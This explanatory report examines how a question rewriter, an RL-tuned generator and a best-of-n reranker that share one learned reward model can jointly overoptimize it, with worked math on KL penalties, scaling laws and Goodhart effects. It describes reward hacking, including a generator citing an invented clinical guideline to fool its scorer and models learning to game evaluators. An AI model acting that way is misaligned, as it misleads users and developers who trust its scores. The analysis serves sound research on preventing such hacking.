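# When an input rewriter, a generator and a reranker all optimize the same learned reward

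## What does it mean for several components to optimize one learned reward?

A question-answering assistant built on a language model often has several parts that work on each reply. One part may rewrite the user's question, or the assistant's standing instructions, before the model reads them. The model then writes several candidate answers, and another part picks the one that the user sees. Developers can tune each part to produce better replies, but tuning requires millions of judgments about which replies are better, and human judges are too slow and expensive for that. Instead, developers commonly use a reward model, which is a neural network trained on human preferences to score an answer to a given question.

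One reward model can serve every component of an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook, lists two uses for the same model. It supplies the reward that trains the generator, and it ranks finished candidates so that the system can return the top one. Sharing a model gives the components the same target but also exposes them all to the same errors. If the model scores confident answers too highly, each component can make them more common in its own way, and the combined effect is not obvious. The harm might grow with each component, level off because one component has already exploited the error as far as possible, or shrink because one component happens to undo what another did.

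The *proxy reward* is the reward model's output. The *true reward* is the quality that people want, which experimenters estimate with human raters or a separate, stronger "gold" reward model. An *exploit* is a feature of the output that the reward model overvalues and that optimization makes more common. *Overoptimization* means raising the proxy reward past the point where the true reward starts to fall. Lambert's *Over Optimization* distinguishes this from overfitting. An overfitted model has memorized its training examples and does badly on new ones, whereas an overoptimized model has really improved at the proxy, but the proxy is flawed.

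As a running example, suppose a user asks an assistant, "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?" A good reply explains that the answer depends on the tablets. The *input rewriter* expands the question into a request for a detailed explanation with a clear recommendation. The *generator*, a language model tuned by reinforcement learning (RL), writes sixteen answers. The *reranker* scores them and returns the one with the highest score. The same reward model was used to tune the rewriter and train the generator, and it now scores the answers for the reranker. The assistant and the small numbers used with it below are invented. Few experiments have studied all three components together.

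### How a reward model learns its scores, and its mistakes

Training starts with pairs of answers to the same question, and an annotator marks the better answer in each pair. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of such judgements. Two models were asked who the South African president is. One answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions change, and suggested checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer, which is correct but also longer and more cautious. A single label cannot show which of these properties led the annotator to prefer it.

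To turn such labels into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give each answer a 50 percent chance of being preferred, a one-point lead gives 73 percent, and a two-point lead gives 88 percent. The reward model is typically a pretrained language model with its output layer replaced by a small one that produces a single number. Training adjusts the network to minimize $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, averaged over the dataset, which pushes the preferred answer's score up relative to the other's. Adding ten points to every score would change nothing, because only differences matter. The preferred answer need not be good, since,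 as Lambert notes, it only has to beat the alternative shown.

The scores can therefore reflect accidental patterns in the pairs. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 pairs from a dataset behind several widely used reward models. When only one answer in a pair was formatted as a list, annotators chose it 65.5 percent of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4 percent of the time. The researchers then rewrote answers so that the two versions differed mainly in one feature (length, list structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness) and compared the reward models' choices with those of human raters. The models' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4 percent of cases.

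A strong preference isn't necessarily an error, though. The reward models heavily favored lists, but so did the human raters, and the two disagreed in only about 15 percent of those cases. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed more than half the time. These figures are rough, with only 100 pairs per feature, but the difference is large.

A preference for a confident tone is a more consistent fault. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. All five tended to score a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. When the hedge came before a correct answer, the models' accuracy in picking out that answer fell by 22.6 percent on average. In the ibuprofen case, such a reward model rewards the wrong thing.

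The effect of length varied more between models. An older model in the same study rewarded padding. Several newer ones, whose makers had curated the training data to remove that bias, favored short answers instead and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long right one. Reward models therefore don't reliably favor long answers. An exploit is specific to a particular reward model, so it matters whether the components share one.

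Set phrases can become exploits too. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT. In 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI audited, that signal scored answers containing either word higher than answers to the same problem without them. The Nerdy setting produced 2.5 percent of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of "goblin". During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy instructions, although the reward applied only with them. An exploit learned under one set of instructions can evidently appear under another, which can be a problem for any system that rewrites its inputs.

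### How each component is tuned

A simple way to tune the input rewriter is *prompt optimization*, which searches for better instructions and leaves the generator's weights unchanged. A developer, or another language model, writes a few dozen candidate instructions. The assistant answers a sample of questions under each one, and the reward model scores the answers. The search keeps the instructions with the highest average score and adds new variants of them for the next round. The alternative is to train a small language model as the rewriter, using the score of the final answer as its reward. With either method, it matters a good deal whether the developer gives the reward model the user's original question or the rewritten one. If the reward model is given only the rewritten one, the rewriter can raise the score by swapping the question for an easier one.

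The generator's tuning changes its weights. It answers a batch of questions, the reward model scores the answers, and an RL algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Left alone, this process can carry the generator far from its starting point and into the reward model's weaknesses, so, as Liu and colleagues describe, developers subtract a penalty for distance from a reference model, normally the generator as it stood before RL:

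$$\text{maximize}\quad \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the tuned generator's distribution over answers, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The distance is the *KL divergence*, which is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under $\pi$ to its probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, averaged over answers drawn from $\pi$. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

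Two outcomes are enough to show it. Let the generator have only two possible replies to the ibuprofen question, one hedged and one flatly confident, and let the reference model produce each half the time. After tuning, the confident reply appears 75 percent of the time. The divergence is

$$0.75 \ln\frac{0.75}{0.5} + 0.25 \ln\frac{0.25}{0.5} \approx 0.304 - 0.173 = 0.131 \text{ nats}$$

No change would give zero. A shift to 90 percent gives 0.37 nats, and a generator that never hedges is 0.69 nats away.

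$\beta$ controls how far the tuning goes. The best solution to the penalized problem multiplies each answer's old probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) starts from this standard result. If the reward model scores the confident reply 1.1 points above the hedged one, setting $\beta = 1$ multiplies the odds of a confident reply by $e^{1.1}$, about three, which gives the 75 percent above. Halving $\beta$ raises the odds to about nine to one.

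The reranker needs no training of its own. In *best-of-n* sampling, the generator draws *n* candidates and the system returns the one with the highest proxy reward, so the only setting to tune is *n*. If the original generator, which hedges half the time, draws two replies, the user gets a hedged one only when both are hedged, which happens a quarter of the time. Best-of-2 therefore returns confident replies 75 percent of the time, the same rate that RL reached with $\beta = 1$, without changing any weights.

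*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the formula $\ln n - (n-1)/n$ for the KL divergence of best-of-n, which gives 1.8 nats for sixteen candidates and 5.9 for a thousand. The formula assumes that no two candidates tie, so it overstates the divergence in the two-reply case. Gao and colleagues also found that RL produces far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar effect, and they warn against using KL to compare amounts of optimization across methods.

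A tight KL limit on the generator does not limit how far the whole assistant's answers move from the reference model's. The KL penalty in the RL objective compares the tuned generator with the reference model *on the same input*. Both receive whatever the rewriter adds to that input, so the penalty does not count the rewriter's effect on the answers. It also does not count the reranker's effect, because the reranker chooses among answers the generator has already produced.

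### Goodhart's law, four ways

The general warning about proxies goes back to the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 discussion of monetary policy that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The version most people quote came later: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Neither version explains how the collapse happens. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms, any of which could affect the ibuprofen assistant.

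*Regressional* Goodhart can arise from noise alone. If the proxy is the true reward plus random error, the highest-scoring of sixteen candidates wins partly because it is good and partly because its error happens to be favorable. Gao and colleagues show that when the true reward $X$ and the error $Z$ are independent and normally distributed, the expected true gain is the proxy gain times $\mathrm{Var}(X)/(\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z))$. With equal variances, a two-point rise in the proxy brings an expected one-point rise in the true reward, so more optimization still helps. But according to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), if the error has a power-law tail thicker than that of the true reward, so that huge errors are not so rare, then higher scores go with lower quality among the top-scoring options.

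*Extremal* Goodhart happens when optimization leaves the range in which the proxy was accurate. Suppose annotators compared answers of 50 to 400 words, and the longer answers in that range really were more complete. A reward model could learn that longer is better and apply this to a 1,500-word essay on ibuprofen that nobody wants. Gao and colleagues also use answer length as their example, and mention seeing optimized models write very long answers when short ones would have been preferable. This mechanism is particularly relevant when components are combined. A rewriter that asks for detail might lengthen answers to 350 words, and RL alone might do the same. Each would stay within the range the annotators compared, but the two together could exceed it.

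In the *causal* form, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but changing the proxy does not change the goal. Having more information tends to make an answer both longer and better. A rewriter that adds "write at least 400 words" to the prompt sets the length directly without supplying any information.

*Adversarial* Goodhart requires another agent that has its own goals and acts on its knowledge of the metric. A generator that can infer that a scorer will judge its reply might cite an invented clinical guideline because the reward model cannot look it up. In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak for this strategy and warned that their results might not hold for models that could use it. Later evidence supports their warning. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that training on harmless-looking shortcuts can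 teach a model to treat the evaluator as separate from the task, and to game it.

### Stacking, saturation and cancelling

Adding a second tuned component to an assistant can have several results. Three of them have names in this report, and each depends on what happens to both rewards.

| Result | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking | Rises | Falls below that of the better component alone |
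| Saturation | Hardly changes | Hardly changes |
| Cancelling | Moves closer to the true reward | Moves closer to the proxy, because the new component removes another's exploit |

The list is not complete: the new component may simply work, and raise both.

Cancelling differs from the other cases because tuning on the proxy gives no component a reason to remove a feature that the proxy rewards. It would have to be a side effect. For example, an instruction that scores well because it asks for sources might also stop the generator from padding. The disappearance of one exploit counts as cancelling only if the whole gap between proxy and true reward shrinks. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model using RL with a penalty for length. Answers got shorter, as intended, but the model became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Neither problem appeared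 in the same training without the penalty.

The combined gain from stacked components can fall short of the sum of their separate gains even when none of them exploits the reward model, so a shortfall is not by itself evidence of exploitation. Suppose the two-reply generator chooses between a right answer and a wrong one, and a faultless reward model scores the right answer 1.1 points higher. The generator starts at 50 percent right. RL with $\beta = 1$ takes it to 75 percent, and so does best-of-2. Adding both gains to the starting 50 percent gives 100 percent. But best-of-2 on top of the RL-tuned generator fails when both draws are wrong, which happens one time in sixteen, so the result is 93.75 percent. That is 6.25 points below the sum, although the reward model has no errors to exploit. If each component alone had reached 90 percent, adding the gains would have given an impossible 130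 percent.

These are ordinary diminishing returns, which also appear in experiments. Gao and colleagues optimized two generators of different sizes against the same reward model. The larger one started out better and gained less, but the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same as the smaller one's. Its smaller gain therefore did not come with more exploitation, though the comparison covers only two sizes.

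In the earlier example of hedged and confident replies, where hedging is the better choice, the proxy rewards are identical to those in the faultless case. But the share of good replies drops from 50 percent to 25 percent under either component alone, and to 6.25 percent under both. This is stacking by the definition above, yet the combined loss of 43.75 points is smaller than the 50 points that the separate losses add up to. A shortfall from the sum can therefore appear when nothing is wrong, and it can also make a harmful combination look milder than expected.

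An experimenter cannot distinguish these two assistants by their proxy reward, and has to estimate the true reward with neither component, with each one alone, and with both. Before calculating any interaction term (the joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects), the experimenter has to check whether the true reward is lower with both components than with the better one alone.

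## How far can one component push the reward before quality falls?

To judge a combination of components, an experimenter first needs to know how the true reward changes as the reranker or the generator alone optimizes the proxy harder. Gao and colleagues measured both in 2022, and much of the later work starts from the formulas they fitted.

### The founding experiment

The researchers replaced human raters with a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI project that trained language models to follow instructions. A generator wrote pairs of answers, and the answer with the higher gold score in each pair counted as the better one. The researchers held back a tenth of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter generator against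 each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO (proximal policy optimization, a standard RL algorithm), and recorded the gold scores of the resulting answers. They scaled the gold scores so that the untuned generator averages zero and one unit is a standard deviation.

With both methods, the average gold score rose, peaked and then fell while the average proxy score kept climbing. Scores on single questions were much more jagged. For the test riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-n with ten candidates returned "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With a hundred candidates, it returned a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, the answer was a pothole, and the gold score rose back to 0.55.

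The gold model is also a reward model, and Gao and colleagues warn that reward models may resemble one another more than they resemble people. If so, the numbers might not carry over to human judgment.

### The two curves

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized answers and the original generator's. The average gold reward followed these formulas:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

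The researchers fitted α and β separately for each method. This β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty, which is usually written with the same letter. Roughly, α sets how fast quality improves at the start, and β sets how strongly further optimization lowers it. Larger proxies had a smaller β under both methods.

The best-of-n curve is a parabola. Its slope, $\alpha - 2\beta d$, reaches zero at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the gain is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. The gain falls back to zero at $d = \alpha/\beta$, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence. With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, quality peaks one standard deviation above its starting level at $d = 2$, or 4 nats, and returns to that level at 16 nats.

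For RL the slope is $\alpha - \beta - \beta \log d$, so the gain peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$. That is about 2.7 times the peak distance, or 7.4 times the KL, so the decline is more gradual than for best-of-n, relative to the peak's position. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the formula can't be right very close to $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite.

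"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" chose its best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, about 6 nats of KL divergence, before running the experiment with up to 60,000, about 10 nats. The formula predicted the new gold scores well, but the paper found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

Regressional Goodhart with normally distributed noise can slow the rise of the gold reward but never reverse it. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the shortfall in α to regressional Goodhart and most of the β term to extremal Goodhart.

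The rise and fall in quality is better established than the logarithm in the RL formula. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) refitted the formula to three methods that train a generator directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model. They trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, and GPT-4 judged the summaries. Quality again rose and then fell as the KL budget grew. With loose budgets, the 6.9-billion-parameter models did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The RL formula fitted with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in $d$, the shape Gao and colleagues gave to best-of-n, fitted about as well as the RL formula.

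In recent RL runs, the gold score still rises and then falls. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trains models with a reward based on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. In its medical run, the gold score on questions unlike the training set peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240. The proxy kept rising to 72 percent, and by step 600 the gap between the two had widened from 29 to 44 points.

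### How far best-of-n moves the answers

The KL divergence of best-of-n is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. To derive it, let $u$ be an answer's percentile by proxy score, from 0 to 1, among all the answers the generator could give. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere in that range, so its density is 1. The best of *n* draws has density $n u^{n-1}$, which is higher at higher percentiles. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density over the best of *n* draws, $\ln n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\ln u]$, where $\mathbb{E}[\ln u] = -1/n$.

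| Candidates | KL divergence (nats) | $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 |

The number of candidates needed rises quickly with distance. With the invented coefficients above, quality peaks at about 148 candidates, but the reranker would need about 24 million to lose the whole gain. A reranker with those coefficients could easily overshoot the best *n*, but would hardly ever do worse than no reranker.

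Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. Their counterexample is a generator with two equally likely outputs, like the hedged and confident replies to the ibuprofen question. The true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however many candidates the generator draws, while the formula grows without limit. With two candidates, the formula already overestimates the divergence by almost half.

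The error comes from repeated answers. Beirami and colleagues show that if no single answer has a probability above δ, the formula overshoots by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. For 64 candidates and a δ of one in a million, that is under 0.01 nats, so the formula is reliable for paragraph-length answers written with some randomness, but not for yes-or-no answers or for any generator that keeps giving the same reply. According to Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, the formula is exact only if there are infinitely many possible outputs and their rewards vary continuously and never tie.

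### Why KL does not compare RL with best-of-n

Gao and colleagues found that RL uses far more KL than best-of-n for a similar effect. We therefore can't add up nats across components, or even conclude that a generator at 20 nats has been through more optimization than a reranker at 3.

Best-of-n stays close to the original generator, and its KL grows only with the logarithm of *n*. In RL, each update starts from the previous one, and without a penalty the KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Much of this KL can come from changes that don't affect the reward. Suppose the original generator opens one answer in a hundred with a certain stock phrase, and after training it always does. That habit alone adds $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats, which is more than the total KL of best-of-64, even if the phrase has no effect on either reward. A well-targeted change can require far less KL.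 Raising the share of confident replies from 50 to 75 percent took only 0.13 nats.

*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) shows that, under certain conditions, best-of-n also comes near the highest expected proxy reward possible for a given KL divergence. In practice, PPO does not come near this limit.

The proxy score is a better measure of optimization. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score, the curves for RL and best-of-n looked much more alike. RL still needed a larger rise in proxy score early on to match best-of-n's gold score, but its gold score later peaked higher.

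In the same experiments, a stronger KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL but did not measurably improve the gold score, so the effect was like stopping training earlier. Lambert, however, writes that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL distance. Gao and colleagues caution that their result may depend on the training settings, so the question is unresolved.

Wahi (2026) argues in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that distance can't rank methods by how vulnerable they are. The proxy may still be accurate far from the starting point, and there may be an exploit close to it. For the input rewriter, there is also no formula like the one for best-of-n. Wahi notes that capping prompt length doesn't usefully limit KL, since one added line can transform the answers.

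### How much the preference data allows

A proxy trained on more comparisons should withstand more optimization. Gao and colleagues found that this held above about 2,000 comparisons, below which their proxies were barely better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons helped a lot, but making four passes over the same ones did not. The researchers could not find a clean law for how the amount of data affects the result.

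Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. The true reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL budget. The theorem behind it concerns a simplified world in which every possible response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ, and any given prompt makes a fraction $p$ of the responses relevant. The gain Δ over a policy that chooses without knowing the rewards then satisfies

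$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Two ceilings limit how far one component can push the reward, and the lower one binds. The KL budget sets one of them. A standard inequality gives $\Delta \le K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for every positive $t$, and minimizing the right-hand side over $t$ gives $\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Mroueh proved the same bound for any reward whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, which explains why proxy gains tend to follow the square root of KL.

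The other ceiling comes from the data. $M$ comparisons can include at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a given prompt. The data carry no information about any other response, so the best guess for each is the average. However a system uses the comparisons, on average it cannot do better than the best of those $2pM$ responses. On average, the best of $m$ normal draws is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln m}$ above the mean. Aouad and colleagues also prove that a suitable choice of pairs and proxy achieves this rate up to a constant factor, even with noisy labels.

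Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ from 2.53 to 3.55, so if the gain were proportional to it, 500 times the data would yield only 40 percent more improvement. The KL budget should grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data, but the theorem doesn't give that budget in nats for a real system because nobody knows $p$.

The test used a modern version of the 2022 design, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as gold and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The researchers sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 test prompts, then recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-*n* reached at any *n* up to 8,192. Across ten proxies of the smallest size, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, accounted for 99.2 percent of the variation in this peak reward. A line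 in $\sqrt{M}$ accounted for 80 percent, and a line in $M$ for 57 percent.

The square root around the logarithm is harder to confirm. Plain $\log M$ reached 99.0 percent in the same comparison, and did slightly better than the square root when the smallest proxies were trained on noisy labels. With clean labels, the square root did better for the two larger proxies. All of these results come from selecting and reweighting sampled responses, since the researchers did not train a generator.

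Under the new law, true reward levels off once the KL budget passes the limit set by the data, whereas in the 2022 curves it eventually falls. Extra budget does no harm in the theory because the proof uses an ideal proxy, which gives every response the reward that the data support, and so gives the average reward to responses that appear in no comparison. Maximizing this proxy can't lower the expected true reward. A neural reward model, by contrast, extrapolates and can give a very high score to an answer unlike anything in its training data.

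### When more candidates must make things worse

An imperfect proxy doesn't by itself guarantee a decline. Wahi's example is a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant: every score is wrong, but the ranking is perfect, and best-of-n never suffers. What matters to a reranker is how the true reward changes along the proxy's ranking, especially near the top. If $r(u)$ is the average true reward of answers at percentile $u$, best-of-n delivers

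$$V(n) = \int_0^1 r(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

Suppose the true quality of each ibuprofen answer equals its percentile under the proxy, except that the top 1 percent cite an invented guideline and have zero quality. The proxy ranks the other 99 percent correctly. A single random answer has an average quality of 0.49. Best-of-4 raises the average to 0.76, and it peaks at 0.81 with around ten candidates before slipping to 0.79 with 16. With 64 candidates, the winner comes from the bad 1 percent nearly half the time, and the average falls to 0.51. It falls to 0.08 with 256 candidates.

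Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, use this representation to work out when the decline has to happen. Differentiating $V$ with respect to *n* gives

$$V'(n) = \int_0^1 r(u)\,(1 + n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du$$

and the best *n* is where this is zero. At $n = 1$ the weight $1 + \ln u$ is negative below the 37th percentile and positive above it, so the first extra candidates help if the upper part of the ranking is sufficiently better than the bottom. As *n* grows, only the very top counts. Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four shapes:

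| As *n* grows | First extra candidates | True reward toward the top of the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | Help | Rises |
| Reward hacking | Help | Falls |
| "Reward grokking" (worse, then better) | Hurt | Rises |
| Immediate decline | Hurt | Falls |

Their theorem that the curve turns at most once for any bounded true reward is too strong. If we change the example so that the best-scoring 1 in 10,000 answers are worth 1, the average still peaks at around ten candidates and sinks to about 0.05 near 460, but then it climbs to 0.63 at 10,000. The proof goes wrong by applying a sign-counting result for a fixed function to a function that changes with *n*. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove the weaker result that $V(n)$ can't have more turns than $r(u)$. The four shapes therefore cover every case where the true reward turns at most once along the ranking.

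Gui and colleagues also work out which kinds of error make the top-ranked answers bad. They take a true reward with a fixed maximum and add independent errors. With normally distributed errors, quality keeps improving as candidates are added. With Laplace errors, which have somewhat heavier tails, it levels off. With still heavier tails, it eventually falls back to that of a random answer, because an extreme score then reflects almost nothing but an extreme error. If the errors are largest for bad answers, even normally distributed errors can make best-of-n worse than choosing at random.

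It is less clear how often this happens with real reward models. In public data with 32 answers per prompt, covering five tasks and several learned reward models, Gui and colleagues found few downturns, all in code generation. They also drew 256 answers per problem on two mathematics benchmarks, and no reward model showed a clear downturn when given both the question and the answer. When they removed the question, accuracy with one reward model peaked at four candidates on the harder benchmark, then fell by 6 points. The clear downturn disappeared when they replaced the question with a placeholder, so the input format seems to have mattered as well as the missing information.

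On GSM8K, the easier of those benchmarks, *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) did find that best-of-n accuracy rises and then falls, so the same set of questions can give either result. Failures may also go unnoticed in small pools. Gui and colleagues show that a flaw confined to a fraction δ of the top answers has little effect until *n* approaches 1/δ, so we can't tell from a pool of 32 answers how a reranker would perform with a thousand.

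## What does theory predict when the components are combined?

The curves Gao and colleagues fitted start from an untuned generator. A reranker behind a tuned generator starts further along the curve, because tuning has already shifted the answers toward high proxy scores. How much further depends on how the scores are distributed and how each component changes them. A few small mathematical models can be solved exactly, and the simplest predicts a poor outcome.

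### Two components that raise the same score

Suppose the untuned generator answers the ibuprofen question many times, and the proxy scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A component of strength $s$ multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{s \cdot \text{score}}$ and rescales. Ideal RL with a KL penalty does exactly this, with $s = 1/\beta$. The density of a score $x$ becomes

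$$e^{-x^2/2}\, e^{sx} \;\propto\; e^{-(x-s)^2/2}$$

This is a normal distribution with the same variance and mean $s$, and its KL divergence from the original is $s^2/2$. Another component of strength $t$ moves the mean to $s + t$, so the total divergence is

$$\frac{(s+t)^2}{2} = \frac{s^2}{2} + \frac{t^2}{2} + st$$

The KL terms don't add, because of the cross term $st$, but their square roots do. So two components that each have a KL of 2 nats alone have a KL of 8 nats together.

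Under the best-of-n law, the true gain is $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence and β is a fitted coefficient, not a penalty. A developer who tunes each component separately and stops at its peak leaves each at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. Two components tuned this way together reach $d = \alpha/\beta$, where the true gain is zero. Under the RL law, they keep 61 percent of the peak gain. With three such components, the true reward ends below its starting point under either law.

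This result rests on the strong assumptions that both components raise the same score, that the scores stay normal with the same spread, and that the true reward depends only on the total distance, through coefficients that Gao and colleagues fitted to one method at a time. They did assume that $d$ adds up across repeated rounds of RL, but they considered rounds that each use a newly trained reward model. Each new reward model restarts the curve, so splitting a distance $d$ into $k$ rounds raises the final gold score by $\beta d \ln k$. Components that share one reward model don't get this gain, because the curve doesn't restart between them.

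A parabola can also arise without any fitted law. Yano and Ishibashi (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring right answers and the highest-scoring wrong ones. They show that wrong answers can win despite a lower average score if their scores vary enough. The same happens with exponential weighting. Let half the answers be right, with scores of mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and half wrong, with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. A total strength of $s$ multiplies the share of right answers by $e^{s + s^2/2}$ and the share of wrong ones by $e^{2s^2}$, before rescaling. The log odds of a right answer are then

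$$s - 1.5\,s^2$$

A single component does best at strength $s = 1/3$, where 54 percent of answers are right. Combining two components of that strength brings the figure back to 50 percent, and combining three brings it down to 38 percent, while the average proxy score rises with each component added. The numbers are invented, but the effect of combining components follows exactly from them.

Rerankers fit this result only roughly, because they choose among a limited number of samples. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a soft version of best-of-n that picks a candidate at random, with probability proportional to $e^{t \cdot \text{score}}$. With many candidates, it approaches exponential weighting, and the strengths add. Ordinary best-of-n applied to an exponentially weighted generator also comes close to this additive result. With the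 same invented coefficients as before ($\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$), each component stops at 4 nats, which the reranker reaches with 148 candidates. The combination lands 15.5 nats from the original generator, compared with 16 if the square roots of the distances added exactly, and keeps 6 percent of the peak gain.

Two rerankers in a row do much less harm. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) uses the fact that best-of-n applied to the output of best-of-n is the same as best-of-$n^2$. Two rounds of best-of-148 therefore equal one round of best-of-21,904. The KL divergence is only 9 nats, and three quarters of the peak gain remains. The winners of one round have similar scores, so the next round has less variation to select on. If scores are normally distributed, best-of-16 raises the average by 1.77 standard deviations, and a second best-of-16 adds only about 1.06. If the later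 reranker rescores the same candidates with the same reward model, it returns the same answer, so the gain has saturated completely.

### When each penalty has its own starting point

Some developers tune a generator in stages and measure the KL penalty in each stage from the model that the previous stage produced. Each stage looks well controlled, but the combined penalty is weaker than either one. If $\pi_1$ is the best solution after one stage and $\pi_2$ after two, then

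$$\pi_2 \;\propto\; \pi_1\, e^{r/\beta_2} \;\propto\; \pi_0\, e^{r/\beta_1 + r/\beta_2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{1}{\beta} = \frac{1}{\beta_1} + \frac{1}{\beta_2}$$

Two stages with a penalty of 1 each are equivalent to a single stage with a penalty of 0.5. In the two-reply ibuprofen example, the share of confident replies rises from 50 to 75 percent in the first stage and to 90 percent in the second. Each stage is penalized only for its own shift, 0.13 nats in the first and 0.07 in the second, but the final generator is 0.37 nats from the original.

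A setting chosen when the model is used can weaken the penalty in the same way. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, blend the tuned and untuned models' predictions for each next word. Blending with a mixing weight of λ approximates a model trained with a penalty of β/λ, so λ = 2 roughly halves the penalty without retraining. In their illustration, replies started to lose coherence at λ = 10.

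The formula for combining penalties applies only when every stage optimizes the same reward. Sessa and colleagues show that best-of-n also solves a penalized problem, with $\beta = 1/(n-1)$. But the reward in that problem is the logarithm of an answer's percentile, not its score, so we can't use the formula to combine a reranker's $1/(n-1)$ with an RL penalty.

The formula also assumes that each stage reaches its exact optimum, which doesn't happen in real training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) derives the general result that $i$ stages with penalty β are equivalent to one stage with penalty β/i. The researchers then trained models to summarize Reddit posts and used a separate gold reward model to compare their summaries with human-written ones. A one-billion-parameter model won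 62.2 percent of comparisons after ordinary RL and 78.1 percent when the researchers regularly reset the penalty's reference point. No weaker single penalty did as well as the resets.

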